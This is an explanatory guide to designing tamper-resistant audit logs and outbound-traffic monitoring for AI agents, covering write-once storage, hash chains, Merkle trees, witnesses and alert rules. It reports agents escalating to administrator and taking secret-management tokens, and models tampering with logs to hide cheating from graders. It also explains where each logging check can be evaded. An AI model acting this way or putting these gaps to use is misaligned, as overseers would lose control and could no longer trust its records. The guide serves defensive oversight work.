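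An investigator can use a hash to check a guess about the text but can't recover the text from it. If someone produces an email and claims that the agent sent it, the hash can confirm or refute the claim, provided that not one character has changed. Plain hashes protect short, predictable data badly. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match, and Sharif acknowledges that hashed data may still be personal data. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this search and still shows when two sessions used the same address.

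The recorder should therefore work out the facts that matter before it hashes anything. For the support company, these include whether the recipient matches the address on file, the recipient's mail domain, the number of bytes, and the customer number for each record the agent read. Customer numbers are personal data too, but without them the company wouldn't know whom to warn after a theft.

Encryption keeps the full text available to whoever holds the key, but it slows work because automatic rules can't search the text and somebody has to approve each decryption. If the key is lost, the text can't be recovered. Encryption can also help when a customer asks the company to erase her data. Sharif's format handles such requests by replacing the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number and time and gives the reason for the deletion. Write-once storage doesn't allow that replacement,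 but if each session's text has its own key, the company can destroy the key and make the text unreadable wherever it is stored.

The hardest choice is whether to record the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. This text can show which document misled the agent, and it may be the quickest way to tell an attack from a mistake. But it can also repeat everything the customer wrote, and because it is the agent's own account, an investigator should treat it as a lead to check against other records. Sharif's format stores only an optional hash of the text, which is useless unless somebody has kept the text itself. For most owners, a sensible compromise is to keep the encrypted text for a few weeks and the structured records for much longer. An investigator who discovers an attack after the text is deleted can still establish what the agent did, but may never be able to find out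 why it did so.

### How much data the log produces

Sharif estimates 500 to 800 bytes for an entry with only the mandatory fields and up to 2,000 bytes with optional ones. If a call and its result together take 2 KB, the support company's log grows by

400,000 calls × 2 KB = 0.8 GB a day,

or 292 GB a year. Sharif's typical compression ratios of 5:1 to 10:1 would reduce a year's records to between 29 and 58 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. Storage cost is therefore no reason to keep only a sample of sessions.

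The full text takes more space, and the amount depends on how the company stores it. Suppose each of the 20 steps in a session adds 4 KB of new text. The harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so saving each input in full takes 840 KB per session, or 16.8 GB a day. Saving each new piece once and referring to it afterwards takes 80 KB per session, or 1.6 GB a day. At that rate, 30 days of text take 48 GB before compression.

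## Storing the log where the agent cannot change it

These records must be stored so that no credential the agent holds or could obtain can be used to change, delete or stop the log.

The difficult part is working out which credentials the agent could obtain. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action may be separate from the software holding the credentials. The support company's model never receives the mail key, for example, but an agent able to run commands on the harness's machine might find the key there. The owner therefore has to list every credential on that machine, then everything those credentials give access to, including places that hold further credentials. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the internal package server, and used it to make themselves administrators there. They then obtained tokens for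 the services that manage OpenAI's secrets and its cloud identities. A log they could alter with any of those tokens would have failed the requirement.

The log's settings need the same protection as its contents, because an agent that can turn off recording can hide its actions without deleting anything. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers both under *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, and also requires alerting designated staff when someone reads, changes or deletes the records without permission.

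### Attempts by models to alter their records

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had tried to hide cheating by tampering with their message logs. In the cases it observed, the tampering did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors read. The attempts targeted automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence that models tried to deceive human reviewers.

The finding shows that the records OpenAI relied on survived the attempts it found, but not that every attempt failed. The models wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, which made the attempts easier to find. A review might miss a successful alteration, or one by a model that didn't write down its plan. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts there were or how it stores the logs, so the finding isn't evidence for write-once storage in particular. An attacker hiding a theft would also have more reason to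 target the records that human investigators read.

### A design that meets the requirement

The log should be in its own cloud account, with administrators who don't run the agents and who sign in with different credentials. If the agents and the log shared an account, anyone who became an administrator there could delete the log.

The recorder, which sends records from the harness to the log account, needs a credential that permits only adding records. Because the recorder runs close to the agent, the owner should assume the agent can steal this credential. The agent could then add false records, which cryptographic checks may help to expose, but it couldn't read, change or delete the true ones.

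An attacker might steal a log administrator's credentials, so the storage should block everyone, including administrators, from deleting records for a set period. The encryption keys need protection too. The recorder should forward each record immediately, because none of these measures protects a record that is still on the agent's machine.

An agent that controls its own machine can still switch the recorder off. If the recorder sends a short "still running" record every minute, a rule in the log account can alert staff when two in a row are missing.

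### How write-once storage works

Write-once rules come from financial record-keeping. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed brokers to keep records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* gives the CD-ROM as an example. Since January 2023, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), brokers may instead use a system that permits changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of them, from which the firm can recreate the original. This is a weaker choice for an agent's log, because someone who takes over the system may be able to alter the trail as well.

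Cloud companies now offer write-once storage as a setting. In S3, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) storage service, this setting is called Object Lock. S3 calls files objects and their containers buckets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that the lock works only in buckets with versioning, where saving a file under an existing name creates a new version and leaves the old one in place.

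Each lock protects one version of a file, and AWS refuses any request to permanently delete that version while the lock lasts. An ordinary delete request appears to succeed, but it only adds a delete marker, which hides the file while the locked version stays in storage. A newer version under the same name can also hide the original. Investigators should therefore list all versions, and the recorder should never reuse a name.

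A retention period keeps the lock in place until a set date. The owner can set a default length for the whole bucket, which AWS counts from each version's creation time. A legal hold lasts until someone removes it. An owner who discovers an attack can place legal holds on the relevant records so that their protection doesn't run out during the investigation. AWS also offers variable retention, in which the final countdown starts only when someone releases a hold, which suits records connected to a case of unknown length.

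Retention periods come in two modes, and the difference between them matters most for an agent's log.

| Protection | Who can end it early |
|---|---|
| Retention period, governance mode | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Retention period, compliance mode | Nobody, including the account's root user, except by deleting the whole AWS account |
| Legal hold | Anyone with permission to manage legal holds |

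The action log should use S3's compliance mode. Governance mode does not protect the log if the agent could obtain the credentials of an administrator with permission to bypass the lock. It also leaves room for accidents, because the S3 web console adds the bypass instruction automatically. An administrator with the permission can therefore delete a locked record the same way as an unlocked one. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first, which is sensible because nobody can shorten a compliance lock and the maximum period is 100 years.

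Other settings can still weaken the lock. A retention period on an individual file overrides the bucket's default, so the recorder's credential shouldn't include permission to set one. A bucket policy can also enforce minimum and maximum periods. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns that the lock doesn't prevent encryption keys from being lost or deleted, so the log account's administrators should control the keys, and as few people as possible should be able to delete them. AWS can automatically copy locked records to another bucket. If that bucket is in a second account with different administrators, the log survives the deletion of the first account. The copy needs its own encryption key, because losing a shared key would make both copies unreadable. The owner should turn on notifications for changes to locks and run a deletion test to confirm that the settings work.

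The retention period has to be longer than the time an attack might go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents first wrote an unexpected file to the package server on 20 April 2026, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 90 days later, on 19 July. With a 60-day lock, the earliest records would have lost their protection by then. A year seems reasonable for the support company.

### Records still on the agent's machine

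The lock protects a record only after it arrives in storage. Until then the record is in the memory or on the disk of the harness's machine, and an agent that takes over the machine can delete it. The number of calls exposed in this way is the rate of calls multiplied by the forwarding delay. At 400,000 calls a day, the support company's agents make about 4.6 calls a second:

- with a delay of 1 second, 4.6 × 1, or about 5 calls
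- with a delay of 5 minutes, 4.6 × 300, or about 1,400 calls

These are averages for all the agents together. The number would be higher in a busy hour. If the company ran its harness on ten machines, each would hold about a tenth of the exposed records.

A session has only 20 calls, so a five-minute delay could leave the entire record of a short attack open to tampering. With that delay, an agent copying 200 customer records a minute would have taken 1,000 before its first log entry was protected, compared with three or four if the delay were one second.

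The owner can close the gap for selected actions by having the harness wait to pass each call to the tool until the log account confirms the record. If a confirmation takes 50 milliseconds, waiting on all 20 calls in a session would add one second, while waiting only on emails would add very little. The record of the result could still go missing, but the investigator would have the record of the call and could ask the mail provider what happened next.

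### Whether the agent should stop when logging fails

Logging also fails for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk or an expired credential. NIST's entry on logging failures, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time and then take further actions it has chosen in advance. Its examples include shutting down the system, stopping the recording and overwriting the oldest records. Overwriting is a poor choice for an agent's log because an attacker could erase evidence by filling the log with junk, and a retention lock would prevent it anyway.

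In the running example, a one-hour failure affects about 830 sessions. If the agents stop, those customers have to wait or speak to staff. If the agents continue, the company has no record of about 16,700 tool calls. At the example's rates, the chance that those sessions include a compromised one is just under 1%, and the chance of a serious compromise is about 1 in 4,400.

Continuing looks like the better choice on those figures only if the failure has nothing to do with an attack. An attacker who can disable the log will probably do so just before the theft. But always stopping would let anyone who can break the logging shut down customer support.

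NIST also describes options between these two. Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* lists a full shutdown, a partial shutdown and a reduced mode of operation, but requires none of them if another logging route exists. *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* warns that such a route may be only a short-term solution.

While logging is down, the support company could sensibly decide tool by tool what its agents may do. They could still look up a signed-in customer's parcel, with the harness keeping the records on its own disk, but they would not send email or read any other customer's data until logging worked again. One gigabyte holds the records of about 500,000 calls, more than a full day's worth, so disk space wouldn't force a quick decision. But those records would remain exposed to tampering, so the company should also set a time limit, perhaps 15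 minutes, after which all the agents stop unless staff have found a harmless cause for the failure.

### Floods, wrong clocks and personal data

An agent can overwhelm a log by producing too many records, deliberately or not. Heavy activity by OpenAI's agents made the package server unavailable on 4 July, and a log server with limited capacity could fail the same way. The log server should limit how much each session can send, so that one agent can't use up the capacity the others need. If it has to drop records, it should log how many it dropped and from which session.

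A flood also costs money, because AWS charges for every version it retains and nobody can delete the junk early. At current prices, a terabyte of junk under a one-year lock would cost about $280. Searching through the junk is a larger burden for the investigator.

A wrong clock can make an email appear to come before the malicious message that caused it. Each record should therefore carry the harness's time, a sequence number and the time the log account received it. The two times should normally differ only by the forwarding delay, so a sudden jump in the gap points to a faulty clock or to records that someone held back. The bucket's default retention period is safer than an end date calculated by the harness, because a harness clock that was a month behind would make every lock a month too short.

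Compliance mode also prevents the deletion of records that should never have been logged. If an engineer turns on full recording of customers' messages by mistake, the company can't erase those messages until the lock ends, even if the law requires it to. The company can still destroy the encryption key for each affected session's text, though it should ask a lawyer whether that counts as erasure. Someone could also destroy keys to get rid of evidence, so two people who don't run the agents should have to approve it, and the structured records should use a different key.

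The company can limit such mistakes by starting with a short lock, because an owner can extend a compliance lock but can't shorten it. It could lock new records for 30 days and extend the lock to a full year only after a scan finds no stray personal data. Staff would need an alert if the scan stopped running, because unscanned records would lose their protection after 30 days.

### What the storage costs

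*S3 cost calculator* (Priyanka, 2026) gives the AWS list prices for northern Virginia as of September 2026. Standard storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month, and write requests $0.005 per thousand. The support company's structured records for a year, 292 GB before compression, would cost $6.72 a month to store. Thirty days of full text, another 48 GB, would add $1.10. A locked copy in a second account would roughly double both figures.

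The number of write requests can matter more than the amount of data:

| How the recorder writes | Requests per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every call and every result as its own file | 800,000 | $120 |
| One file per second | 86,400 | $13 |
| One file every five minutes | 288 | $0.04 |

Cutting the forwarding delay from five minutes to one second costs this company about $13 a month for each machine that writes its own files.

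The company should keep the records in standard storage, because moving them to archive storage would cost more than it saves. A year of records costs $6.72 a month in standard storage and would cost about 30 cents a month in the cheapest archive class. But AWS charges $0.05 per thousand files to move them there, according to Priyanka, and a year of one-second files is 31.5 million files, so the move would cost about $1,600 to save less than $7 a month. AWS also bills for an extra 40 KB of data per archived file, about four times the size of the file itself, according to its *Amazon S3* pricing page. In standard storage, investigators can read the records without first waiting for AWS to restore them.

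## Proving that no entry was altered or removed

A storage lock that protects the log from attackers doesn't stop the log's owner from giving outsiders a false record. Suppose a customer of the support company suspects that an agent emailed her data to a stranger, and the company gives her a copy of the log to show that this didn't happen. The company controls the account, chose the lock's settings and selected the records she received. It could also have put an edited version of the log in a second locked bucket. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for agent audit records, notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. A regulator or an insurer would have the same problem.

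These outsiders need a tamper-evident log, in which a check will detect any alteration. The methods below detect tampering but can't restore deleted records, so the owner still needs the lock.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent sessions, traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents. If *rᵢ* is record number *i*, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, the hash of entry *i* is

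*hᵢ* = H(*rᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, but real hashes usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the order of customer 48213 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Emailed 3,000 customer records to a stranger | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | Closed ticket 90417 | b90a | 42f7 |

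Suppose an attacker changes entry 2 to "Emailed the parcel's location to customer 48213". Anyone who recomputes its hash gets e35d instead of b90a, which exposes the change. If the attacker replaces b90a with e35d, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash comes out as 18c4 instead of 42f7.

But computing a hash requires no secret, so the attacker can also replace 42f7 with 18c4. The whole chain then passes the check, and only someone who kept the original 42f7 elsewhere would notice. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because entry 1 is still a valid chain without entries 2 and 3.

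Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain by changing or deleting an entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000. The check caught nine of the ten changes and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both at the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. The simulated attacker did not try to recompute the later hashes. At their recorder's speed, recomputing a day's chain of 400,000 entries would take about 20 seconds.

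A chain protects only the data that goes into the hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft that has since expired, proposes a log format for agents. Its hash covers fields such as the tool's name, the time and the cost, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. Someone could therefore change the recipient of an email in the log and every hash would still match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for agents, includes a hash of the contents in each entry and stores the encrypted contents separately, so its operator can erase a customer's data and still verify the chain.

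### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key makes a chain harder to rewrite. The recorder can tag each record with a keyed hash, also called a message authentication code, instead of a plain hash. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. However, the recorder needs the key to make tags, so an attacker who takes over its machine gets the key too.

In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, worked out how to limit the damage. Their recorders change the key as they go and destroy the old ones. In the simplest version, each key protects one entry:

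1. An auditor chooses a first key, *K₁*, gives it to the recorder and keeps a copy on another machine.
2. The recorder uses *K₁* to tag entry 1.
3. The recorder computes the next key, *K₂* = H(*K₁*), and erases *K₁*.
4. The recorder tags entry 2 with *K₂*, computes *K₃*, erases *K₂*, and continues in the same way.

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only *K₅₀₁*. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a secure hash function, so he can't recover the earlier keys. He can write false entries from 501 onwards, but he can't produce a valid tag for an altered version of entry 500 or any earlier entry. The auditor, who can derive every key from *K₁*, will find the mismatch. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity.

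If each entry only has its own separate tag, an attacker can delete the most recent entries and the older ones will still be valid. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) addresses this with Nitro, a high-speed recorder for operating-system events. Nitro keeps a running tag in memory that covers every entry so far, so the tag won't match a shortened log. It also saves older tags from time to time to help the auditor find where tampering began. Nitro encrypts these saved tags because an attacker who could read them could delete recent entries and put back an old tag that matched the remaining log.

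The recorder must be fast enough to tag an entry before the attacker gains control of the machine, and it must not lose entries when the machine is busy. In seven overload tests on a 36-core machine, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. eAudit, a fast recorder with no tamper protection, lost up to 4.9%. Adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit without redesigning the rest raised its losses to between 10% and 52%. QuickLog2 also increased the processor time of the programs it monitored by 16% to 895%. Nitro's increase was typically 10 to 25 times smaller in the overload tests.

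The support company makes so few tool calls that it could use almost any of these methods without losing data. Data loss matters more to an owner who records every file and program that a fleet of coding agents opens.

Forward integrity does little for the customer who distrusts the company. Anyone who holds *K₁* can compute all the later keys and write any history, so she gains no protection if the company holds it. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, describes a later design, Logcrypt, that lets outsiders check a log without the secret key. Even with Logcrypt, the company could create a second log with fresh keys and show her that one.

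### Merkle trees

Chains are also inefficient for proving things about a single entry. To show the customer that her entry belongs to a chain ending in a certain hash, the company would have to give her every later entry, or at least a digest of each one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof might take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, whereas their own design needs 3 KB.

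Their design uses a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log of four entries, the recorder computes:

- the hash of each entry: *h₁*, *h₂*, *h₃* and *h₄*;
- the hash of each pair: *h₁₂* = H(*h₁* ‖ *h₂*) and *h₃₄* = H(*h₃* ‖ *h₄*);
- the root: *R₄* = H(*h₁₂* ‖ *h₃₄*).

A change to any entry changes its hash, the hash of its pair and finally the root.

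An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree with a given root. Suppose entry 3 is the customer's and she already knows *R₄*. The company gives her the entry and two hashes, *h₄* and *h₁₂*. She then:

1. hashes her entry to get *h₃*;
2. combines *h₃* with *h₄* to get *h₃₄*;
3. combines *h₁₂* with *h₃₄* and compares the result with *R₄*.

If they match, her entry is in the tree, and she has confirmed this without seeing anyone else's record. Each record includes a random value, so she can't guess the contents of entry 4 and check the guess against *h₄*.

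The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Eighteen levels hold 262,144 entries and 19 hold 524,288, so the proof for a day's 400,000 entries needs 19 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 608 bytes. If the company records calls and results separately, it has 800,000 entries, and the proof needs one more hash, for a total of 640 bytes.

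A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had three entries. In the version of the tree that today's public logs use, the unpaired third hash moves up a level unchanged, so the old root was *R₃* = H(*h₁₂* ‖ *h₃*). To prove that the log has only grown since then, the company gives her *h₁₂*, *h₃* and *h₄*, and she makes two checks:

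- H(*h₁₂* ‖ *h₃*) must equal the old root, *R₃*;
- H(*h₁₂* ‖ H(*h₃* ‖ *h₄*)) must equal the new root, *R₄*.

Suppose the company has altered entry 2 in the meantime. The altered entry gives a different *h₁₂*, which fails the first check. The original *h₁₂* passes the first check but fails the second, because the company built the new root from the altered entry. To pass both, the company would need two different inputs with the same hash.

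Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to agents' actions, reports that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates. Such logs are also fast enough for the support company. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, about 380 times the company's average rate.

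Both proofs depend on a root that the customer can trust. If she gets it from the company only when she complains, the company can build a new tree from altered entries and give her the new tree's root.

### Independent witnesses

The company can solve this by regularly sending its latest root to a witness, someone it doesn't control. The witness checks a consistency proof from the previous root to the new one, then signs and keeps the new root, the number of entries and the time. An outsider checking the log later gets the root directly from the witness. A root doesn't reveal the records' contents, although the number of entries shows how busy the company is.

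If the company did this once a minute, it would send 46 KB of roots a day to each witness. About 280 tool calls would occur between roots, and someone in control of the log could still alter or remove the newest entries until the next root reached the witness. *CUSTOS* (2026) is a security design whose log fixes its state in this way every 1,000 entries. It therefore claims to detect only alterations made after the state is fixed, and only while its signing key is safe.

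Witnesses can also expose a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version passes every internal check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested forks at ten positions. Neither the chain nor the tree revealed any of them, but comparison with published roots revealed all ten.

This works only if the outsiders compare their roots with the same witness, or the witnesses compare roots with one another. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and require that some auditor checks every root. They also have clients pass on each new root as soon as they receive it, so a client can't later help the log's owner hide an entry.

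A witness could be an outside auditor, a public transparency log, or a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with its arrival time. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposes a scheme in which services that distrust one another link their histories. Two independent witnesses are safer than one because the company would have to corrupt both.

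*Agent Flight Recorder* combines all of these structures except the changing keys. It chains the events, groups every 100 of them into an epoch with its own Merkle root, *Mₜ*, and then links the epochs:

*Rₜ* = H(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*)

A missing epoch breaks this second chain. The recorder publishes each *Rₜ* on a public blockchain. It can also encrypt each event's contents under a separate key, so the operator can let an auditor read three of 100 events without revealing the other 97.

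The full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event on an ordinary computer, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. For the support company, this would add up to a little over two minutes of processing a day.

With the tree in place, the recorder's check caught every change, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. However, Bindschaedler and colleagues tried only ten positions per attack in a single run, and the catches at the end of the log required the tree's original hashes to survive. An attacker who controlled the machine could replace those hashes too, unless a copy existed elsewhere. The results show that the software matches the mathematical predictions, but they don't measure how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

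### Whether a public blockchain adds anything

A public blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain helps when two organisations have a dispute but did not agree on a witness beforehand. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They think a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor.

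They didn't test any of these alternatives, so when they found that only the blockchain version allowed neutral verification, they were comparing it with versions that had no witness. A blockchain also requires prior arrangements. The outsider has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, and she needs the records and proofs, which the blockchain doesn't store. The company can also delay publishing a root, so somebody has to watch for gaps.

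The cost depends heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The support company would pay about $9 a day on the cheaper network or $27,500 a day on Ethereum. Both estimates assume particular fees and one published root per 100 events.

The support company can name its witnesses in its customer contracts, so a blockchain would add little beyond a record that doesn't depend on any one witness staying honest or in business. A blockchain would make more sense for agents that deal with agents run by many unfamiliar companies.

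### Answers that cite the wrong record

An intact log can still mislead a reader who matches an answer with the wrong entry. For example, an agent might tell a customer that her parcel is in Leeds and cite a genuine tracking record for someone else's parcel. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a receipt to prevent such mix-ups. The receipt uses one hash to link four things: the exact words of the claim, the source passage, the source's version, and the sequence of actions that produced the answer.

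When parts of the receipts were swapped between different runs, claims and sources, the check detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. Keeping the citation and the action log as separate records exposed only 18% of the swaps in which an attacker attached a claim to the wrong run. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, while the joint receipts reached 99%. Creating a receipt took 0.19 milliseconds and checking it took 0.47 milliseconds.

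The receipts don't show that the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues wrote 16 false claims that reused the source's wording, and their simple word-matching rule accepted all of them, although the receipts were intact. They therefore check support separately. Their design also relies on the recording software to write true entries, so it can't detect an entry that was false when written.

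### What each method detects

The table assumes that an attacker or the owner controls the log and tries to hide something. "Omission" means the recorder never wrote the entry, while "deletion" means someone later removed it from the middle of the log.

| Method | Change | Deletion | Truncation | Reordering | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Only if later hashes stay as they were | Only if later hashes stay as they were | No | Only if later hashes stay as they were | No |
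| Changing keys | Yes, for entries before the takeover | Yes, for entries before the takeover | Yes, with a protected running tag | Yes, for entries before the takeover | No |
| Merkle tree alone | Only if the old root survives | Only if the old root survives | Only if the old root survives | Only if the old root survives | No |
| Chain or tree with witnesses | Yes, once a witness has the root | Yes, once a witness has the root | Yes, once a witness has the root | Yes, once a witness has the root | No |

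The entries for changing keys don't apply to an attacker or owner who holds the first key.

No method in the table detects an omitted action or a false entry, because a hash can cover only what the recorder gives it. Stone acknowledges in the draft that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both problems with aider, a coding agent. They modified aider's harness to keep a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made the harness omit the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

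Omissions also happen without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records gave no sign of them. Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

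Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't reveal an action the harness left out of the log. Suppose an agent at the support company sends two approved emails and the harness logs both. If the agent also sends a third email without approval and the harness leaves it out, the log is identical, down to every hash, signature and witnessed root. Any check that uses only the log gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't prove that every email had approval. The proof doesn't apply if the check can also use a complete record from a source outside the harness's control.

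The Certificate Transparency standard has the same limit. It defines how to prove that a log contains a record, but *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that each application must still specify which events need one.

A second record can fill part of the gap. Dai and colleagues compared each harness's record with a separate record of the messages passing between the harness and the model. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The support company could use the mail provider's log or signed receipts as its second record.

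Even then, a mismatch may not reveal who acted. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the account. To find out, the investigator needs the gateway to record which program sent each email.

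## Watching outbound traffic and choosing what triggers an alert

An egress proxy can supply a second record of an agent's actions, made outside the harness. The record is complete only if every outbound request has to pass through the proxy.

### A single route out

An agent that can run commands can bypass a proxy setting by opening its own connection. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends configuring the network so that the agent's machine can send traffic out only through the proxy. A design from CNCF (2026), an open-source software foundation, does this with common programs. The web server NGINX forwards the agent's requests, firewall rules drop all other outbound traffic, and OpenTelemetry handles the audit records.

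Owners tend to overlook traffic from tool servers. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is usually a separate program, often on another machine, and it makes its own connections. If the support company's email tool were an MCP server, a firewall around the agent alone would not record the outgoing message. GitHub documents this limit for its Copilot coding agent, whose firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool.

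GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes another of the company's designs, which puts the agent on a private network behind a firewall. Tool calls go through a gateway in a separate container, and requests to the model go through a separate proxy. In any layout, the tool servers' traffic should also go through the egress proxy, and each server should have a narrower allowlist than the agent. The support company's email tool needs to reach only the mail service, and its database tool needs no outside destination.

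### Four sources of traffic data

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | Cost | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Each name the machine asks for, and when | How much data followed, if any; connections straight to a numerical address | Low: the company's lookup server only has to log requests it already handles | Low to moderate: names show which sites an agent visits |
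| Connection records | Numerical addresses, times, durations, bytes in each direction | The site's name, if several sites share an address; the content | Low per record, but there are many records | Low to moderate: sizes and timing can give away topics |
| Server name in an encrypted connection | The site's name, even at a shared address | The page and the content; also the name, if an extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides it | Moderate: needs a proxy or firewall that reads the connection's opening message | Low to moderate |
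| Full inspection at an egress proxy | The full web address, the content and any recipient named in it | Anything the sender encrypted separately | High: decryption takes processing power, and every machine must trust the proxy's certificate | High: prompts, passwords and customer data pass through in readable form |

The proxy in GitHub's *Security Architecture* reads the server name without decrypting anything, checks it against a blocklist and then an allowlist, and refuses any name on neither list. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, a repost of an AWS article, treats this filtering as a first layer, and an owner can also filter name lookups and inspect content. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* notes that restricting an agent to certain pages of a site requires decryption.

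Someone who observes encrypted traffic can sometimes infer its content without decrypting it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes work by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' encrypted responses from the lengths of the pieces they arrived in, and inferred the topic of 53%. The company should therefore restrict access to connection records, even though they contain no text.

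For the support company, the first three sources are probably enough. Its harness already records each email's recipient and size before encryption, so decrypting the same email at the proxy would mainly create another readable copy. Full inspection is more useful for coding agents, whose scripts can send data out without the harness recording it.

### Seven alert rules

| Alert | Signal | Harmless cause | Example |
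|---|---|---|---|
| Denied connection | The proxy refuses a destination that is not on the allowlist | A software update adds an address for usage statistics | A support agent's machine tries to reach a file-sharing site |
| First-seen destination | An agent contacts a domain that no agent with its task has contacted before | A supplier moves its service to a new domain | A coding agent uploads a file to an unfamiliar domain |
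| Unusual volume | The bytes sent exceed the normal range for the task | A customer asks for her full order history | A session that should send about 4 KB sends 2.4 MB |
| Regular timing | Connections go out at nearly equal intervals | The log recorder sends its "still running" record every minute | A machine contacts an unknown server every 60 seconds after its sessions have ended |
| Internal scanning | One machine tries many internal addresses in a short time | An inventory program counts the company's machines | A machine that needs three internal services tries 200 addresses |
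| Request to a cloud credential service | A program asks the cloud for the key that belongs to its machine | A cloud software library fetches the key when it starts | A script written by a coding agent makes the request |
| Use of a planted credential | Someone presents a false key that has no legitimate use | An employee finds the key in a file and tries it | A login attempt arrives with a database key that exists only in a decoy file |

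The egress proxy can't supply all of these signals. Internal scanning stays inside the company's network, so detecting it requires connection records from there. Requests to a cloud credential service usually go to a fixed internal address and also bypass the proxy. An agent that obtains the machine's key from this service gains the machine's permissions, which may be much wider than its own. Stride's *Network egress control*, a vendor's guide, advises blocking the service's address first because it is quick to do. If the harness itself needs the key, the owner can block only the agent's processes from the address and raise an alert when one of them tries to reach it.

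Lists of known-bad addresses are a poor substitute for the first-seen rule. Elastic reports that the agents in the July 2026 break-in kept moving between ordinary public services, which leaves few fixed addresses to list. The company sells a rule for AI programs that contact unusual domains, and another for AI programs that encode or split up data shortly before connecting. A third raises an alert the first time an identity looks up which AWS account its key belongs to. Both a thief testing a stolen key and a new deployment script can trigger it. Elastic gives no error rates for these rules.

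Scheduled jobs cause many of the false alarms about timing. In a small demonstration on synthetic traffic, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that simple statistical detectors flagged harmless periodic activity. A language model with access to background notes classified one burst of this activity as a probable backup. An owner can get much of the same benefit without a model by listing each scheduled job's machine, destination and usual time, and exempting only traffic that matches all three.

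### Why denied connections are worth following up

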